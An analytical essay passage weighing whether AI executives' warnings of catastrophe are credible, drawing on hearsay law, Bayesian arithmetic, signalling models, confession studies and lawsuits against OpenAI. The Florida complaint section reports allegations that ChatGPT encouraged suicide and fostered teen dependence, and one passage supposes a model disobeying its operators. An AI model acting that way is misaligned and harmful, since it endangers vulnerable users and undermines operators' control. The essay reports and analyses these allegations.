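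The justices gave several reasons for trusting the confessions. McDonald had made them spontaneously, to close acquaintances, soon after the shooting, and other evidence supported them. He "stood to benefit nothing" by confessing, and he was in the courtroom, where either side could have questioned him if the judge had allowed it. An executive's public warning compares poorly, since he gives it to an audience, often in a planned interview, and may benefit in ways that McDonald could not. The private fears that, according to Coxon, executives confided to him look more like McDonald's confessions, because confiding in a colleague does not advertise a product. But a private remark also carries less risk if the speaker expects the colleague to keep it secret. McDonald seems to have understood his risk, since he later urged one of the friends he had confessed to not to "mess him up".

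The drafters of the federal rules wanted to extend the exception to its logical limit. They added statements that would expose the speaker to criminal liability and statements that would make him an object of "hatred, ridicule, or disgrace". They thought the fear of disgrace was as strong a motive as the fear of losing money. The House of Representatives accepted criminal liability but struck out disgrace as too weak a guarantee of reliability. The Senate agreed, though it acknowledged that the proposal had considerable support and that Nevada, New Mexico and Wisconsin would admit such statements. In federal court, therefore, the scorn an executive attracts by warning about his own product counts as against his interest only if it threatens to cost him money or expose him to legal liability.

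### Half a sentence at a time

Most statements contain more than one claim, and some of them may not hurt the speaker. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), another Supreme Court case, police had stopped Reginald Harris in a rented car with 19 kilograms of cocaine. Harris told a federal agent that he was carrying it for Fredel Williamson. At Williamson's trial, Harris refused to testify, even with immunity, which made him unavailable as a witness. The trial judge let the agent repeat everything Harris had said.

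The Supreme Court held that the exception covers only remarks that individually damage the speaker. Harris gave up his only possible defence by saying he knew there was cocaine in the suitcase, but he did himself little harm by saying it belonged to Williamson, and he might have hoped that would get him a lighter sentence. The majority pointed out that "one of the most effective ways to lie is to mix falsehood with truth", so a damaging remark does not make the remarks around it more credible.

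The justices disagreed about how to apply this. Justice Scalia stressed that an innocent-sounding remark can be damaging in context, as when a bank robber mentions that he lawfully bought a gun that morning. Justice Kennedy would have admitted neutral remarks connected to a damaging one but excluded self-serving ones. Justice Ginsburg, writing for four justices, would have excluded everything Harris said, because police had caught him in the act and he spent most of his confession making Williamson look like the important one.

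According to Weinberger, Altman said in 2015 that AI would probably end the world but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". A court applying *Williamson* would exclude the second half. Altman ran Y Combinator, which made its money by investing in young companies, so a forecast of great ones was good for its business.

The first half then has to qualify as a statement against interest by itself, and it is hard to say which of Altman's interests it damaged. He had no AI product to sell, and the AI safety company he had recently backed could only gain if people took the danger seriously. A reasonable person in his position could therefore have said the same thing without being at all sure of it, though that doesn't show that Altman was lying.

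A court that applied *Williamson* to the remark would produce the shortened quotation that Tom's Guide complains about. But the judge would need the whole sentence to decide whether any of it qualified, because the Supreme Court told judges to read each remark in context. The whole sentence sounds like an investor telling a technology audience that there is money to be made first. Justice Ginsburg's approach would probably exclude both halves.

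Amodei's estimate is harder to divide into reassuring and worrying parts, because a 25 percent chance of a bad outcome implies a 75 percent chance of a good one. A judge who admitted only the 25 percent figure would in effect admit the other as well.

The sentence that executives signed in 2023 has a different weakness. It concerns the risk "from AI", not the signatories' own products or conduct. An executive who signs it admits no more about his company than about his competitors. In this he resembles Harris, who talked most readily about someone else.

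### What a warning could earn and what it could cost

A plaintiff cannot satisfy the rule just by showing one way a warning might have hurt the speaker. Kennedy quoted the evidence scholar Charles McCormick, who wrote that courts exclude a statement that is against interest in one respect if the speaker had another motive likely to make him misrepresent the facts. The drafters' notes give the example of a suspect in custody who admits guilt and names an accomplice. He may be trying to please the police, though the same words to a friend would qualify easily. In an older Mississippi case, the speaker had confessed to a murder for which his brother was facing trial, and the court suspected that he was trying to save his brother. The possible gains from warning therefore matter as much as the possible harms, and both have changed since 2015.

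| Speaker and date | Possible gains from warning | Possible costs of warning |
|---|---|---|
| Altman at Y Combinator, 2015 | Attention; more interest in the AI safety company he had backed | Some ridicule, but no AI customers to lose and no company to regulate |
| Heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, 2023 | Publicity for products that sound powerful; investors; recruits who care about safety; a say in the rules | Nervous customers; stricter laws; quotations for future plaintiffs |
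| Heads of the same companies, late 2026 | A reputation for candour with lawmakers and recruits; influence over the rules | Damages or court orders; binding laws; lost customers; at Anthropic, a lower price for its shares |

In the 2015 interview, Altman said people fear nuclear plants more than coal because they are more sensitive to "theatrical extreme risk" than to the slow and boring kind. He probably knew that people would remember a line about the end of the world.

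Some evidence suggests that such talk already worried the industry. In The Obsolete Newsletter, Garrison Lovely retells an account from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers* of a 2014 meeting to which Mark Zuckerberg invited Musk, hoping to get him to tone down his warnings. According to Metz, Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that the push into AI by companies like Facebook would harm the world. However, the rule counts only harm to the speaker's own interests, and this harm would have been to Facebook.

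Lovely suspects that Altman meant what he said in 2015, partly because Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had made the idea current the year before. More generally, he would bet that what the founders said a decade ago is close to what they thought, because investors, lawyers and regulators were not yet pressuring them. This is a reasonable argument for sincerity, but it relies on the founders having had little to lose by speaking, while a court applying Rule 804(b)(3) would trust the warnings only if making them had been against the founders' interests.

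A commenter on Lovely's article was more suspicious, noting that OpenAI started as a safety organisation. The commenter thought Altman's behaviour fit someone who talked up the risk of extinction to attract money and support, then played it down once that benefited him more. Lovely largely accepted that this was possible. If that is what happened, the warnings were in Altman's interest from OpenAI's first day.

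### Marketing and regulatory capture

By 2023 OpenAI had a famous product, so critics could easily explain the warnings as marketing. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) quoted the paper's own columnist, Brian Merchant, who had argued that if you are in Altman's position, "apocalyptic doomsaying" about AI's terrifying power "serves your marketing strategy". An essay in the science magazine Undark argued that AI scientists benefit too, because they look important if their work could end human existence. It added that taking the warning seriously would require little, since the likely response was white papers, workshops and donations to sympathetic laboratories.

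The other charge is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz speculated that the publicity might be linked to executives' calls for regulation. The Los Angeles Times compared this to Facebook and other social media companies, which asked for regulation and then took part when lawmakers wrote it.

In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that the warnings were meant to divert attention. In early 2023 politicians were discussing discrimination and deepfakes, and the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. Talk of extinction made those problems look small and implied that only the companies could control what they had built. That September the president of the European Commission repeated the extinction sentence in a speech, and seconds later praised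 the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. Kayser-Bril also observes that the nuclear industry, which faces real risks of catastrophe, has always played them down. He has no document showing a plan. He thinks it more likely that the executives saw how well the story worked and pushed it than that they secretly agreed on it.

These critics show that the speakers had a motive, but not that any customer or investor came to OpenAI because Altman sounded frightened. The executives' choice of what to sign is better evidence. In March 2023, as Goudarzi (2023) reported, more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders asked laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. No executive from the major AI companies backed that letter, according to the Los Angeles Times. Two months later, several of them signed the sentence about extinction, which included no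 request to stop anything. Musk signed the March letter, and soon afterwards reporters learned that he was backing a rival to ChatGPT.

The audience also affects whether a warning was against the speaker's interest. According to Capital Brief, Altman described the bad case as "lights out for all of us" on StrictlyVC, a podcast about venture capital, so he evidently wasn't afraid of alarming investors. The same year he told a Senate subcommittee that the technology could go "quite wrong". Although senators are not police officers, a judge might still compare Altman to a suspect who wants to please the authorities, because the senators could write the rules for his company.

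Lovely's main reply to the theory that the warnings are marketing is that the biggest companies don't make them. Besides Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, he quotes Satya Nadella of Microsoft, who in 2023 was "not at all worried" about the arrival of human-level AI, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon, who called the fear of an AI overlord "overhyped". Andy Jassy's 2024 letter to Amazon's shareholders praised AI without mentioning extinction. This is good evidence against an industry-wide conspiracy, but weaker evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic, because newcomers, unlike Microsoft, need attention. Lovely makes a stronger point when he observes that by 2024 AI companies no longer needed doomsday talk to attract investors and engineers, if they ever had.

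He replies to the capture theory that Google, OpenAI and Meta all fought California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed. He describes the bill as the first real attempt at binding AI safety rules in the United States. Companies that wanted strict regulation would be unlikely to oppose such a bill, so the simple version of the theory looks wrong. Their opposition is consistent with Kayser-Bril's version, because companies hoping for voluntary rules would oppose a binding bill.

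The fight over the bill also shows that binding rules would have hurt the companies, so a warning that made such rules more likely was to that extent against their interest. But whether the warning qualifies under Rule 804(b)(3) depends on what a reasonable executive would have expected when he spoke. If he expected a friendly hearing and some voluntary commitments, he was not risking much.

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the field's pioneers, made a more definite sacrifice when he left Google in 2023 so that he could talk freely about the dangers. Most people would find him more believable for having given up the job. But the rule requires a statement to be against the speaker's interest "when made", and once he had resigned he had no job left to lose by speaking. The same is true of Coxon's post about Anthropic. A judge could treat the resignation and the warning as one act, but the text of the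 rule doesn't clearly support that reading.

### Late 2026

It is now easier to identify how a warning could harm the executive who makes it. Plaintiffs quote executives' warnings in complaints, California's attorney general is suing OpenAI, and Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public. If the head of a company in that position owns a large stake and says that its product might kill everyone, he may lower the value of his own property and give the other side a statement to quote in court, which is the kind of harm to a speaker's interest that the rule has always recognised.

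He may also have less choice about whether to warn than he did in 2023. A company selling shares has legal reasons to disclose dangers, so a warning in its filings protects it as well as hurting it. After years of public warnings, an executive who told a city council there was nothing to worry about would look dishonest or badly informed. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI told New York's council that even a 1 percent risk of catastrophe was unacceptable, but a flat denial might have done the company more harm. The reaction to Coxon's post showed that some of the public still suspects such warnings are a sales pitch.

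For Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, the Anthropic researchers who supported Coxon, damage to Anthropic counts as a personal loss only as far as it affects their jobs or any shares they own. They were repeating more bluntly what their chief executive had said for years, so they may not have expected him to fire them for it.

The best candidate would be a new and specific warning that an executive gave, unprompted, about his own company's product just before a share sale. A reasonable person would probably not give that warning unless he believed it. A federal court would still not admit it under this exception if the executive could testify.

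### Hatred, ridicule and social disgrace

California's *Evidence Code section 1230* (1965) keeps a category that Congress struck out, statements that risked making the speaker "an object of hatred, ridicule, or social disgrace in the community". It also covers statements against the speaker's financial and legal interests. California's version applies to the nonprofits because they are suing in San Francisco.

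A rule that counts the risk of ridicule or hatred suits the warnings better than the federal rule does. In 2015, a person who worried publicly about AI ending the world risked ridicule, and Zuckerberg was still dismissing the fear a year later. By 2023 that risk had shrunk, at least for someone signing alongside Hinton and more than 350 others. Since then, hatred has become the more likely risk. Executives who say their industry has a one-in-four chance of ending very badly, and keep building, invite anger. They may also seem unusually honest, and they know that too.

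The broader list of interests doesn't help the nonprofits. Section 1230 also requires that the speaker be unavailable and have "sufficient knowledge of the subject", which is difficult when the subject is the end of the world. Under the California Supreme Court's decision in *People v. Westerfield* (2019), whoever offers the statement must also show that it is reliable enough to admit despite being hearsay, according to a passage reproduced by Alexi, a legal research company. Altman's 2015 remark would probably be inadmissible in a California case against OpenAI.

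The statements would have a better chance of being admitted under a state rule reprinted in H2O's *803(24): Statements Against Interest*, whose wording appears to be that of Texas. It covers statements that expose the speaker to hatred, ridicule or disgrace, and it applies whether or not the speaker can testify. A judge there would have to decide whether somebody running Anthropic in September 2025 would have said "25 percent" on a stage without believing it. Amodei's reputation as a worrier would count against the plaintiff, because someone already expected to give warnings risks less disgrace by giving another. The judge could reasonably admit or exclude Amodei's statement, but would probably exclude Altman's line about great companies even under this rule.

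## How much should a warning of this kind change what we believe?

One executive's warning should probably raise a reader's estimate of the danger by a few percentage points, and by less if warning helps the executive's business. Outside a courtroom nobody has to apply the hearsay rules, so a reader can give some weight even to a warning that did not harm the speaker's interests. But she still has to infer that the executive believes the warning and that it is true.

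If people rarely speak against their own interest, even a warning that would ruin the speaker shows only that the speaker believes it, not that the warning is true.

### A worked example

The strength of evidence for a claim depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Evidence with a ratio of 1 should not change how strongly we believe the claim.

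The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an executive who believes AI is dangerous warns the public with probability 0.6, and one who doesn't believe it warns with probability 0.2, perhaps for the publicity. Suppose also that executives are moderately good judges of the danger, believing in it with probability 0.7 if it is real and 0.4 if it is not. Finally, assume the danger affects whether an executive warns only by affecting what he believes.

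If the danger is real, the probability of a warning is 0.42 from a believer (0.7 × 0.6) plus 0.06 from a non-believer (0.3 × 0.2), or 0.48. If the danger is not real, the probability of a warning is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.36. The likelihood ratio is 0.48/0.36, or 1.33. A listener who thought the danger 10 percent likely started with odds of 1 to 9. The warning raises them to 1.33 to 9, a probability of about 13 percent.

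Critics who call the warnings marketing imply that non-believers warn more often than this. If non-believers warn with probability 0.5, the ratio falls to 0.57/0.54, or about 1.06, and the listener's estimate ends up at about 10.5 percent.

| Invented case | Likelihood ratio | A 10 percent estimate becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Non-believers sometimes warn (0.2) | 1.33 | 12.9 percent |
| Warning pays, so non-believers often warn (0.5) | 1.06 | 10.5 percent |
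| Warning is so costly that non-believers never do it | 1.75 | 16.3 percent |
| Non-believers sometimes warn (0.2), but executives judge the danger much better (they believe in it with probability 0.9 if it is real, 0.1 if not) | 2.33 | 20.6 percent |

If people who don't believe in the danger never warn of it, anyone who does warn must be sincere. Sincerity is the most we can establish from the argument from interest, and with these numbers that raises the listener's estimate of the chance of catastrophe to only about 16 percent. An ordinary warning from a better judge of the danger would raise it further. Samuel Jay's argument that insiders see the alarming results first could therefore matter more than the argument from interest, if seeing those results makes insiders better at forecasting a catastrophe.

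The same arithmetic applies to executives who don't warn. In the first case in the table, silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.52/0.64, or about 0.81, which lowers a 10 percent estimate to about 8 percent. To show that the warnings are not standard sales talk, Garrison Lovely listed technology leaders who dismiss the danger. His list makes it more likely that Amodei is sincere, but it is also some evidence that Amodei is wrong. That evidence is weaker if Jensen Huang, who sells chips to the whole industry, would have compared AI to a microwave oven regardless of what he privately thought.

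We also learn less from a warning if we already know what the speaker thinks. In 2023, Amodei put the chance of catastrophe between 10 and 25 percent, so anyone who remembered that learned little from his estimate of 25 percent in 2025.

If the speaker also publishes his evidence, we can no longer assume that the danger affects the warning only through his belief. For example, if a company released a test in which its model disobeyed its operators, outside researchers could examine the test, and the chief executive's sincerity would hardly matter.

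### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it and the listener can't check it. The standard model comes from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). The sender knows something the receiver doesn't and sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Crawford and Sobel showed that the sender will reveal only the rough range in which the truth lies. They also showed that the receiver learns more when the two have closer preferences, provided they settle on the most informative way of communicating. Kono and Kandori corrected mistakes in one of the proofs in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (2021), but the theorem still holds.

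A simple version of the model, again with invented numbers, shows how an executive's interests affect what we can learn from him. Suppose the danger is equally likely to be anywhere on a scale from 0 to 100, and the public wants the strictness of the rules to match it exactly. The executive knows the true figure but wants rules 10 points laxer. Both sides dislike large departures from the rules they want much more than small ones (in the usual version, the loss grows with the square of the departure). If the public believed any exact figure he gave, he would understate the danger, so an exact figure from him isn't credible.

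The executive can credibly say only "high" or "low", and he says "high" only when the danger is above 70. The public sets rules at 85 if he says "high" and at 35 if he says "low", the midpoints of the two ranges. He has no reason to lie, because when the danger is exactly 70 he wants rules at 60, which is equally far from 35 and 85.

Now suppose he wants rules 10 points stricter than the public does, perhaps because they would keep out smaller rivals. He will say "high" whenever the danger is above 30, so the public can infer only that it is somewhere above 30, or 65 on average. If he and the public differ by 25 points or more in either direction on how strict the rules should be, the public can learn nothing from what he says and should ignore it.

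One version of the argument from interest is therefore sound. A warning is stronger evidence if it comes from someone who would rather have lax rules, even if giving it does him no harm. But the model assumes that the executive knows the true danger, and with AI that is in doubt.

Michael Spence's 1973 paper *Job Market Signaling* explains how a difficult action can be convincing when words are not. Employers can't see how able an applicant is, but able people find it easier to get through school. If employers pay graduates enough to make school worthwhile for able applicants but not for others, a degree reveals ability even if the graduate learned nothing useful. The signal would fail if school were equally hard and equally rewarding for everyone.

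A warning that loses customers is good evidence of sincerity only if a sincere executive has more reason to accept the loss than an insincere one does. A sincere executive may have more reason because he hopes the warning will make a catastrophe less likely. An insincere executive would accept the loss only if he expected to gain more in publicity or influence.

Many people find it suspicious when a chief executive warns that AI may kill everyone and keeps building it. Under the cheap-talk model, his words can still carry some information, because he would presumably die in the catastrophe too and so shares part of the public's interest. But he also collects much of the profit, while everybody bears the risk. Under the signalling model, the evidence is what he gives up. Cancelling a profitable AI system would be a strong signal, since someone who thought it harmless would lose the money and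 gain no safety. Continuing to build is therefore some evidence that he isn't sincere, but it is weak evidence, because a sincere executive may expect a less careful rival to build the same thing if he stops.

People often have two ways to communicate, one of which carries a greater penalty for misreporting. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) models this by adding to ordinary talk a second kind of message in which misreporting is penalized. Anthropic can warn in interviews or in the registration statement for its share sale, where a false statement could bring a lawsuit. Although readers might therefore trust the registration statement more, even managers who doubted the danger would probably include the warning there, because disclosing a danger also protects the company. A reassurance in the same document would be more informative, because the company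 could expect investors to sue if it proved wrong.

### Experiments on speakers who surprise their listeners

Psychologists have tested whether people find a speaker more convincing when he argues against his own side. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion* describes a well-known experiment, published by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams in 1966, in which a criminal who argued for stronger law enforcement was very persuasive. Listeners presumably thought a criminal would say this only if he meant it.

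*Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes a 1978 experiment by Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken that separated two reasons a listener might discount a speaker. Participants learned about a small town in the American West whose main employer had to change how it disposed of waste. The employer could make major changes and risk financial trouble, or make gradual ones and risk permanently polluting a river. The researchers described the problem so that participants started out neutral. Participants then received part of a campaign speech in which a lawyer running for mayor took the environmental side.

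The researchers varied what participants knew about the lawyer. He had ties either to industry or to environmental groups, and he was speaking either to company workers or to an audience of environmentalists and businessmen who depended on tourism. Participants who learned that he had environmental ties thought he was sincere, but they found him less persuasive than a lawyer with industry ties who gave the same speech. They suspected that his background had distorted his view of the facts, which the researchers called a knowledge bias. Participants who learned that he was telling an audience what it wanted to hear doubted his sincerity as well. The researchers called this a reporting bias.

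A reporting bias makes an executive's words weaker evidence of what he believes, while a knowledge bias makes his belief weaker evidence of the danger. Altman may have had a reason to tell senators what they wanted to hear, so a listener could suspect a reporting bias. With Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher, a listener is more likely to suspect a knowledge bias, since people who already fear AI are probably more inclined to take jobs like his. A listener could therefore be certain that Hubinger is honest and still discount his estimate. *When Sources Honestly Provide Their Biased Opinion* (Wallace, Wegener and Petty, 2020) likewise argues that thinking someone biased is different from thinking him untrustworthy, and that each affects his credibility separately.

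If these results carry over to AI, a warning from Huang would convince more people than the same warning from Hubinger. It would also deserve more weight, because Huang has dismissed the danger for years and would probably need new evidence or a better argument to change his mind.

The effect isn't universal. Wood lists nine earlier studies in which speakers who defied expectations were generally more persuasive and seemed more honest, but notes that other researchers didn't always get the result they predicted. In a 1968 experiment by Koeske and Crano, a speaker who took the expected position lost a little credibility but persuaded people as well as a speaker they knew nothing about. Wood also expected the advantage to disappear when a speaker's position was very far from the listener's, because the listener would call it biased whoever it came from. A prediction of human extinction within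 a decade would be that far from what many people believe.

### Jurors and confessions

Jurors tend to give confessions too much weight, even when they can see why a confession might be false. Kassin and Sukel (1997), in *Coerced Confessions and the Jury*, had 85 psychology students act as jurors and read transcripts of a murder trial. In some versions the defendant confessed under little pressure, and in others under heavy pressure from a detective who, according to a later review, displayed his gun. The students recognised that the high-pressure confession was less voluntary and said it had influenced them less. But it made them more likely to convict, even when the judge had struck it from the record.

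That review, *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0* (Kassin, Cleary and colleagues, 2025), reports similar results for professionals. Researchers gave 132 experienced judges a case summary. Most of the judges who read about a high-pressure confession considered it coerced, but the confession still substantially increased the number of guilty verdicts. The review also cites a meta-analysis of 83 samples, in which coerced confessions led to higher conviction rates than no confession, but lower rates than voluntary confessions.

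In 1997, Saul Kassin and Katherine Neumann gave people case files with weak circumstantial evidence, plus a confession, an eyewitness, a character witness or nothing more, according to the Association for Psychological Science. The confession produced the most convictions. Palo Alto University's *When innocent confess* reports that potential jurors know false confessions happen, but generally still think that someone who confesses is probably guilty.

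Confessions are often true, but false ones are not rare. Kassin and colleagues report that false confessions contributed to nearly 30 percent of the Innocence Project's DNA exonerations in the United States. In a broader register of more than 3,600 exonerations, 13 percent of those exonerated had confessed. These figures cover only known wrongful convictions, so they don't show what share of all confessions are false.

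Jurors who think an innocent person would never confess reason much like campaigners who say executives would never give warnings they didn't mean. But detectives may question a suspect for hours, and Amodei faced no such questioning at the Axios summit, so the experiments don't show that the public overrates AI warnings. They do suggest that people have trouble ignoring a self-damaging statement even after deciding that they should. Someone who has dismissed Altman's warnings as marketing may still be more frightened than if she had never heard them.

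### What a confessor knows and a forecaster doesn't

Knowing that a speaker is sincere tells us far more when he is confessing than when he is forecasting, because a murder suspect normally knows whether he killed the victim. Suppose a guilty suspect has a 0.99 probability of believing he did it, and an innocent suspect has a 0.01 probability. A confession that we knew to be sincere would then have a likelihood ratio of 99. In the AI example, an executive's warning that we knew to be sincere had a ratio of only 1.75.

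Even someone who confesses can be sincerely wrong. The Association for Psychological Science quotes a man who blamed his confession on a false memory and said, "I believed what I was saying was true." Such sincere mistakes are unusual in confessions but very common in forecasts about the effects of technology.

A confession is also easier to check than a warning, because the crime it describes either happened or didn't. In Vermont in 1819, according to Kassin and colleagues, Stephen and Jesse Boorn confessed to killing their sister's husband, Russell Colvin. A court sentenced both to death, and Stephen was waiting to hang when Colvin turned up alive in another state. Investigators can also disprove a confession by showing that the suspect was elsewhere, finding the real culprit or testing DNA. None of these methods has an equivalent for a catastrophe that might happen in the next decade.

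Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance of catastrophe is especially hard to refute, because it is consistent with either outcome. The usual way to test a forecaster is to collect many of his forecasts and check whether about a quarter of the events he called 25 percent likely happened. Nobody can do that for human extinction. Amodei's forecasts about nearer events, such as what AI will be able to do next year, can be tested, but accuracy on those doesn't guarantee accuracy on catastrophes.

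Insiders also make statements that are closer to confessions. Jacob Coxon knows whether Anthropic's executives expressed fear to him in private, just as a researcher who says her company skipped a safety test knows whether it did. If such a statement hurts the person who makes it, the argument from interest applies almost fully, because that person is very unlikely to be sincerely mistaken. But a skipped test does not by itself show that a catastrophe is likely, and the listener has to judge that separately.

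### Adding up several warnings

More than 350 people signed the 2023 sentence about extinction, but each signature is not necessarily new evidence. In the first case in the table, one warning has a ratio of 1.33. If ten executives give such a warning, and each formed his belief from separate evidence, we can multiply the ratios. The result is about 18, which raises a 10 percent estimate to about 66 percent.

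Suppose instead that all ten got their belief from the same source, so that either all of them hold it or none do. Ten warnings then make us almost certain that they hold it, but give no further evidence about whether the source was right. The combined ratio can't exceed 1.75, so the estimate rises only to about 16 percent, and another 340 signatures would barely change it.

The real case lies between these extremes, probably nearer to the shared source. Altman and Musk founded OpenAI together, and several of Anthropic's founders used to work there. Many of the signatories had read the same books and papers. Hubinger and Samuel Marks were responding to Coxon's post, and Coxon was partly reporting what others at Anthropic believed. The three posts are good evidence that the fear is common inside the company, but they are not three independent estimates of the danger.

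Research on confessions shows how evidence that looks independent can come to depend on a single statement. In an experiment that Kassin and colleagues describe, researchers accused someone of stealing money from an office, though a participant had been with that person in another room at the time. Of the participants told that the accused had denied the theft, 95 percent continued to support the alibi, but only 45 percent did when told that the accused had admitted it. In another study, five fingerprint experts re-examined pairs of prints from their own past cases, and misleading information about the suspect changed 17 percent of judgments that had been correct. Investigators can then mistake the altered evidence for corroboration of the confession.

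Something similar could happen in an AI laboratory. A researcher who knows that her chief executive puts the danger at 25 percent may find an ambiguous test result more alarming than she otherwise would, and her alarm may then seem to confirm his estimate. Researchers at a company whose leaders dismiss the danger could just as easily be influenced in the other direction.

Kassin and colleagues recommend that police keep forensic examiners from learning about a confession until they have judged the evidence. A company could likewise ask researchers privately for their estimates and reasons before they see anyone else's. The reasons would show whether the researchers were relying on separate experiments or on the same essay. If a researcher who had set out to show that the danger was exaggerated gave a worrying estimate, that would be stronger evidence than another signature on the 2023 statement.

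## What have plaintiffs used the warnings to prove?

Plaintiffs have used the warnings mainly to argue that AI companies knew of a danger, which is easier to prove than the danger itself. Some also offer the warnings as proof that AI could kill everyone. Others compare what the companies knew with what they advertised, and argue that the advertising misled people. No trial has tested any of these arguments, and the plaintiffs' accounts of what the companies did are still allegations.

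### Truth, notice and inconsistency

A plaintiff who offers Sam Altman's 2015 remark to prove that AI will probably end the world needs a hearsay exception or exclusion. She doesn't need one if she offers it only to prove notice, meaning that he had thought about the danger before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

She might also argue that the remark is inconsistent with an advertisement that calls ChatGPT safe. If she claims that Altman didn't believe the advertisement, she needs only evidence of what he thought. If she claims that the advertisement was false, she has to prove that ChatGPT is dangerous, and if she uses the remark as proof, she is again offering it for its truth.

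Notice alone doesn't make a company liable, because the danger must also be real. In most product cases, the plaintiff has an injury to show, so the argument is about what the manufacturer knew. Nobody can show an injury from human extinction, so a plaintiff who proves that Altman feared it must still prove that he had reason to fear it.

| What the plaintiff has to show | How a warning can help | The usual gap |
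|---|---|---|
| Foreseeability, for negligence | Notice: the company expected harm | It has to be roughly the kind of harm that happened |
| Recklessness, for gross negligence and punitive damages | Notice, plus proof that the company went ahead without proper precautions | A company that talks about a danger and spends money on reducing it can look careful |
| Failure to warn | Notice: the company knew something its customers didn't | The executives gave their warnings in public |
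| Deception | Inconsistency: the company told customers something else | A forecast about future AI may not contradict a claim about today's product |
| A danger grave enough to justify a halt | Truth | The speaker may be sincere and wrong |

The gap in the first row causes the most trouble in the current suits. A toymaker's memo about the risk that its paint will catch fire is poor evidence that it foresaw a child choking on a loose wheel.

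### The Clarkson class action

In June 2023 the Clarkson Law Firm filed a proposed class action against OpenAI and Microsoft in a federal court in California. The anonymous plaintiffs mainly complained that OpenAI had taken millions of people's private data from the internet to train its models. According to Courthouse News, they quoted Altman's remark to show that the company disregarded the risk to humanity. They were using the remark as evidence that OpenAI had notice of the risk, to support the claim that it was reckless. The second half of the remark, about the great companies that will arise in the meantime, is the more damaging part, because it makes Altman sound as though he had weighed the end of the world against good investments and accepted the result.

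The plaintiffs relied on outside experts to argue that the danger was real. They compared AI to a plane that over half of surveyed experts thought had at least a 10 percent chance of crashing and killing everyone on board. Those experts did not speak for OpenAI, so the plaintiffs would probably have needed an expert witness to defend the figure at trial.

The survey and the remark were relevant mostly to the relief the plaintiffs wanted, and had little to do with their own injury. If OpenAI took their data unlawfully, it did so whether or not AI causes a catastrophe. The plaintiffs asked for a temporary freeze on commercial access to OpenAI's products and on further development, until the company had set up an independent council to approve the products' uses, new security measures and a compensation fund. They withdrew the suit voluntarily that September, before the court had ruled on any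 of this.

### Florida's complaint

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, brought ten claims against five OpenAI entities and Altman personally. *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) quotes the 2015 remark and Altman's blog post from the same year, in which he wrote that a superhuman machine might wipe us out while pursuing some other goal. It also quotes his later comment that AI could design new pathogens or hack into computer systems, and lists supplies he has said he keeps in case AI attacks, including guns, gold, antibiotics and gas masks.

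The supplies are better evidence of Altman's beliefs than the speeches are, because he had to pay for the supplies. Since he is a defendant, Florida should have little trouble with the hearsay rule in using any of this against him.

But most of this evidence shows notice of a danger other than the harms alleged. Florida's case is about people whom ChatGPT allegedly encouraged to kill themselves, teenagers who became dependent on it, and a man accused of shooting eight people at Florida State University, two of whom died. Altman's warning about a machine that wipes out humanity in passing doesn't describe any of these events. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 acknowledged that the model, when given unsafe input, "may generate undesirable content such as giving advice on committing crimes." That statement is much better evidence of foreseeability than any remark about the end of the world,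 because it concerns this line of products and this kind of harm.

The same is true of gross negligence. Florida alleges that OpenAI moved the launch of its GPT-4o model to the day before a Google release, cut months of safety testing to a week, and went ahead after Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time. One employee complained that the company had organised the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. If Florida can prove this, it hardly needs the 2015 interview. The interview can't substitute for that proof, because someone who fears superhuman machines may still test a chatbot properly.

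One of Florida's claims does depend on ChatGPT posing a real risk of extinction. A design can be defective if the product's risks outweigh its benefits, and Florida alleges that the defendants know ChatGPT could cause harm "including—according to them—the extinction of humanity". A court can only weigh a risk that exists, and Florida uses the defendants' own statements as evidence of this one, in place of expert testimony. Altman's 2015 warnings were about superhuman machine intelligence, years before ChatGPT came out, and he doesn't say in any of the passages Florida quotes that the chatbot itself could kill everyone. As a fallback, the complaint's next paragraph makes the same argument from self-harm and violence.

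Florida's deception claim barely uses the warnings. Under the state's consumer protection statute, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, and a company that knew or should have known this faces a penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation. OpenAI advertised that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default". Altman could consistently think that ChatGPT is safe for a teenager this year and that some later system may destroy the world. OpenAI has also said that safety is core to its mission, and the warnings may even help it defend that statement, since a company that took extinction seriously would say the same. The contradiction would come from the company's conduct instead. Relying on a New Yorker article, Florida alleges that OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on AI that might turn against humanity, and delivered 1 or 2 percent.

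When it announced the suit, the Florida Attorney General's Office accused OpenAI of "falsely assuring users it was safe". OpenAI would have a weak defense in its chief executive's public warnings, which began before the company existed, because a useful warning tells the people at risk about the danger they face. A mother who had heard Altman warn about the end of the world would have learned nothing about chatbots and self-harm. OpenAI instead said of the two shootings Florida describes that its models had repeatedly encouraged the alleged gunmen to seek real-world support, according to Action News Jax.

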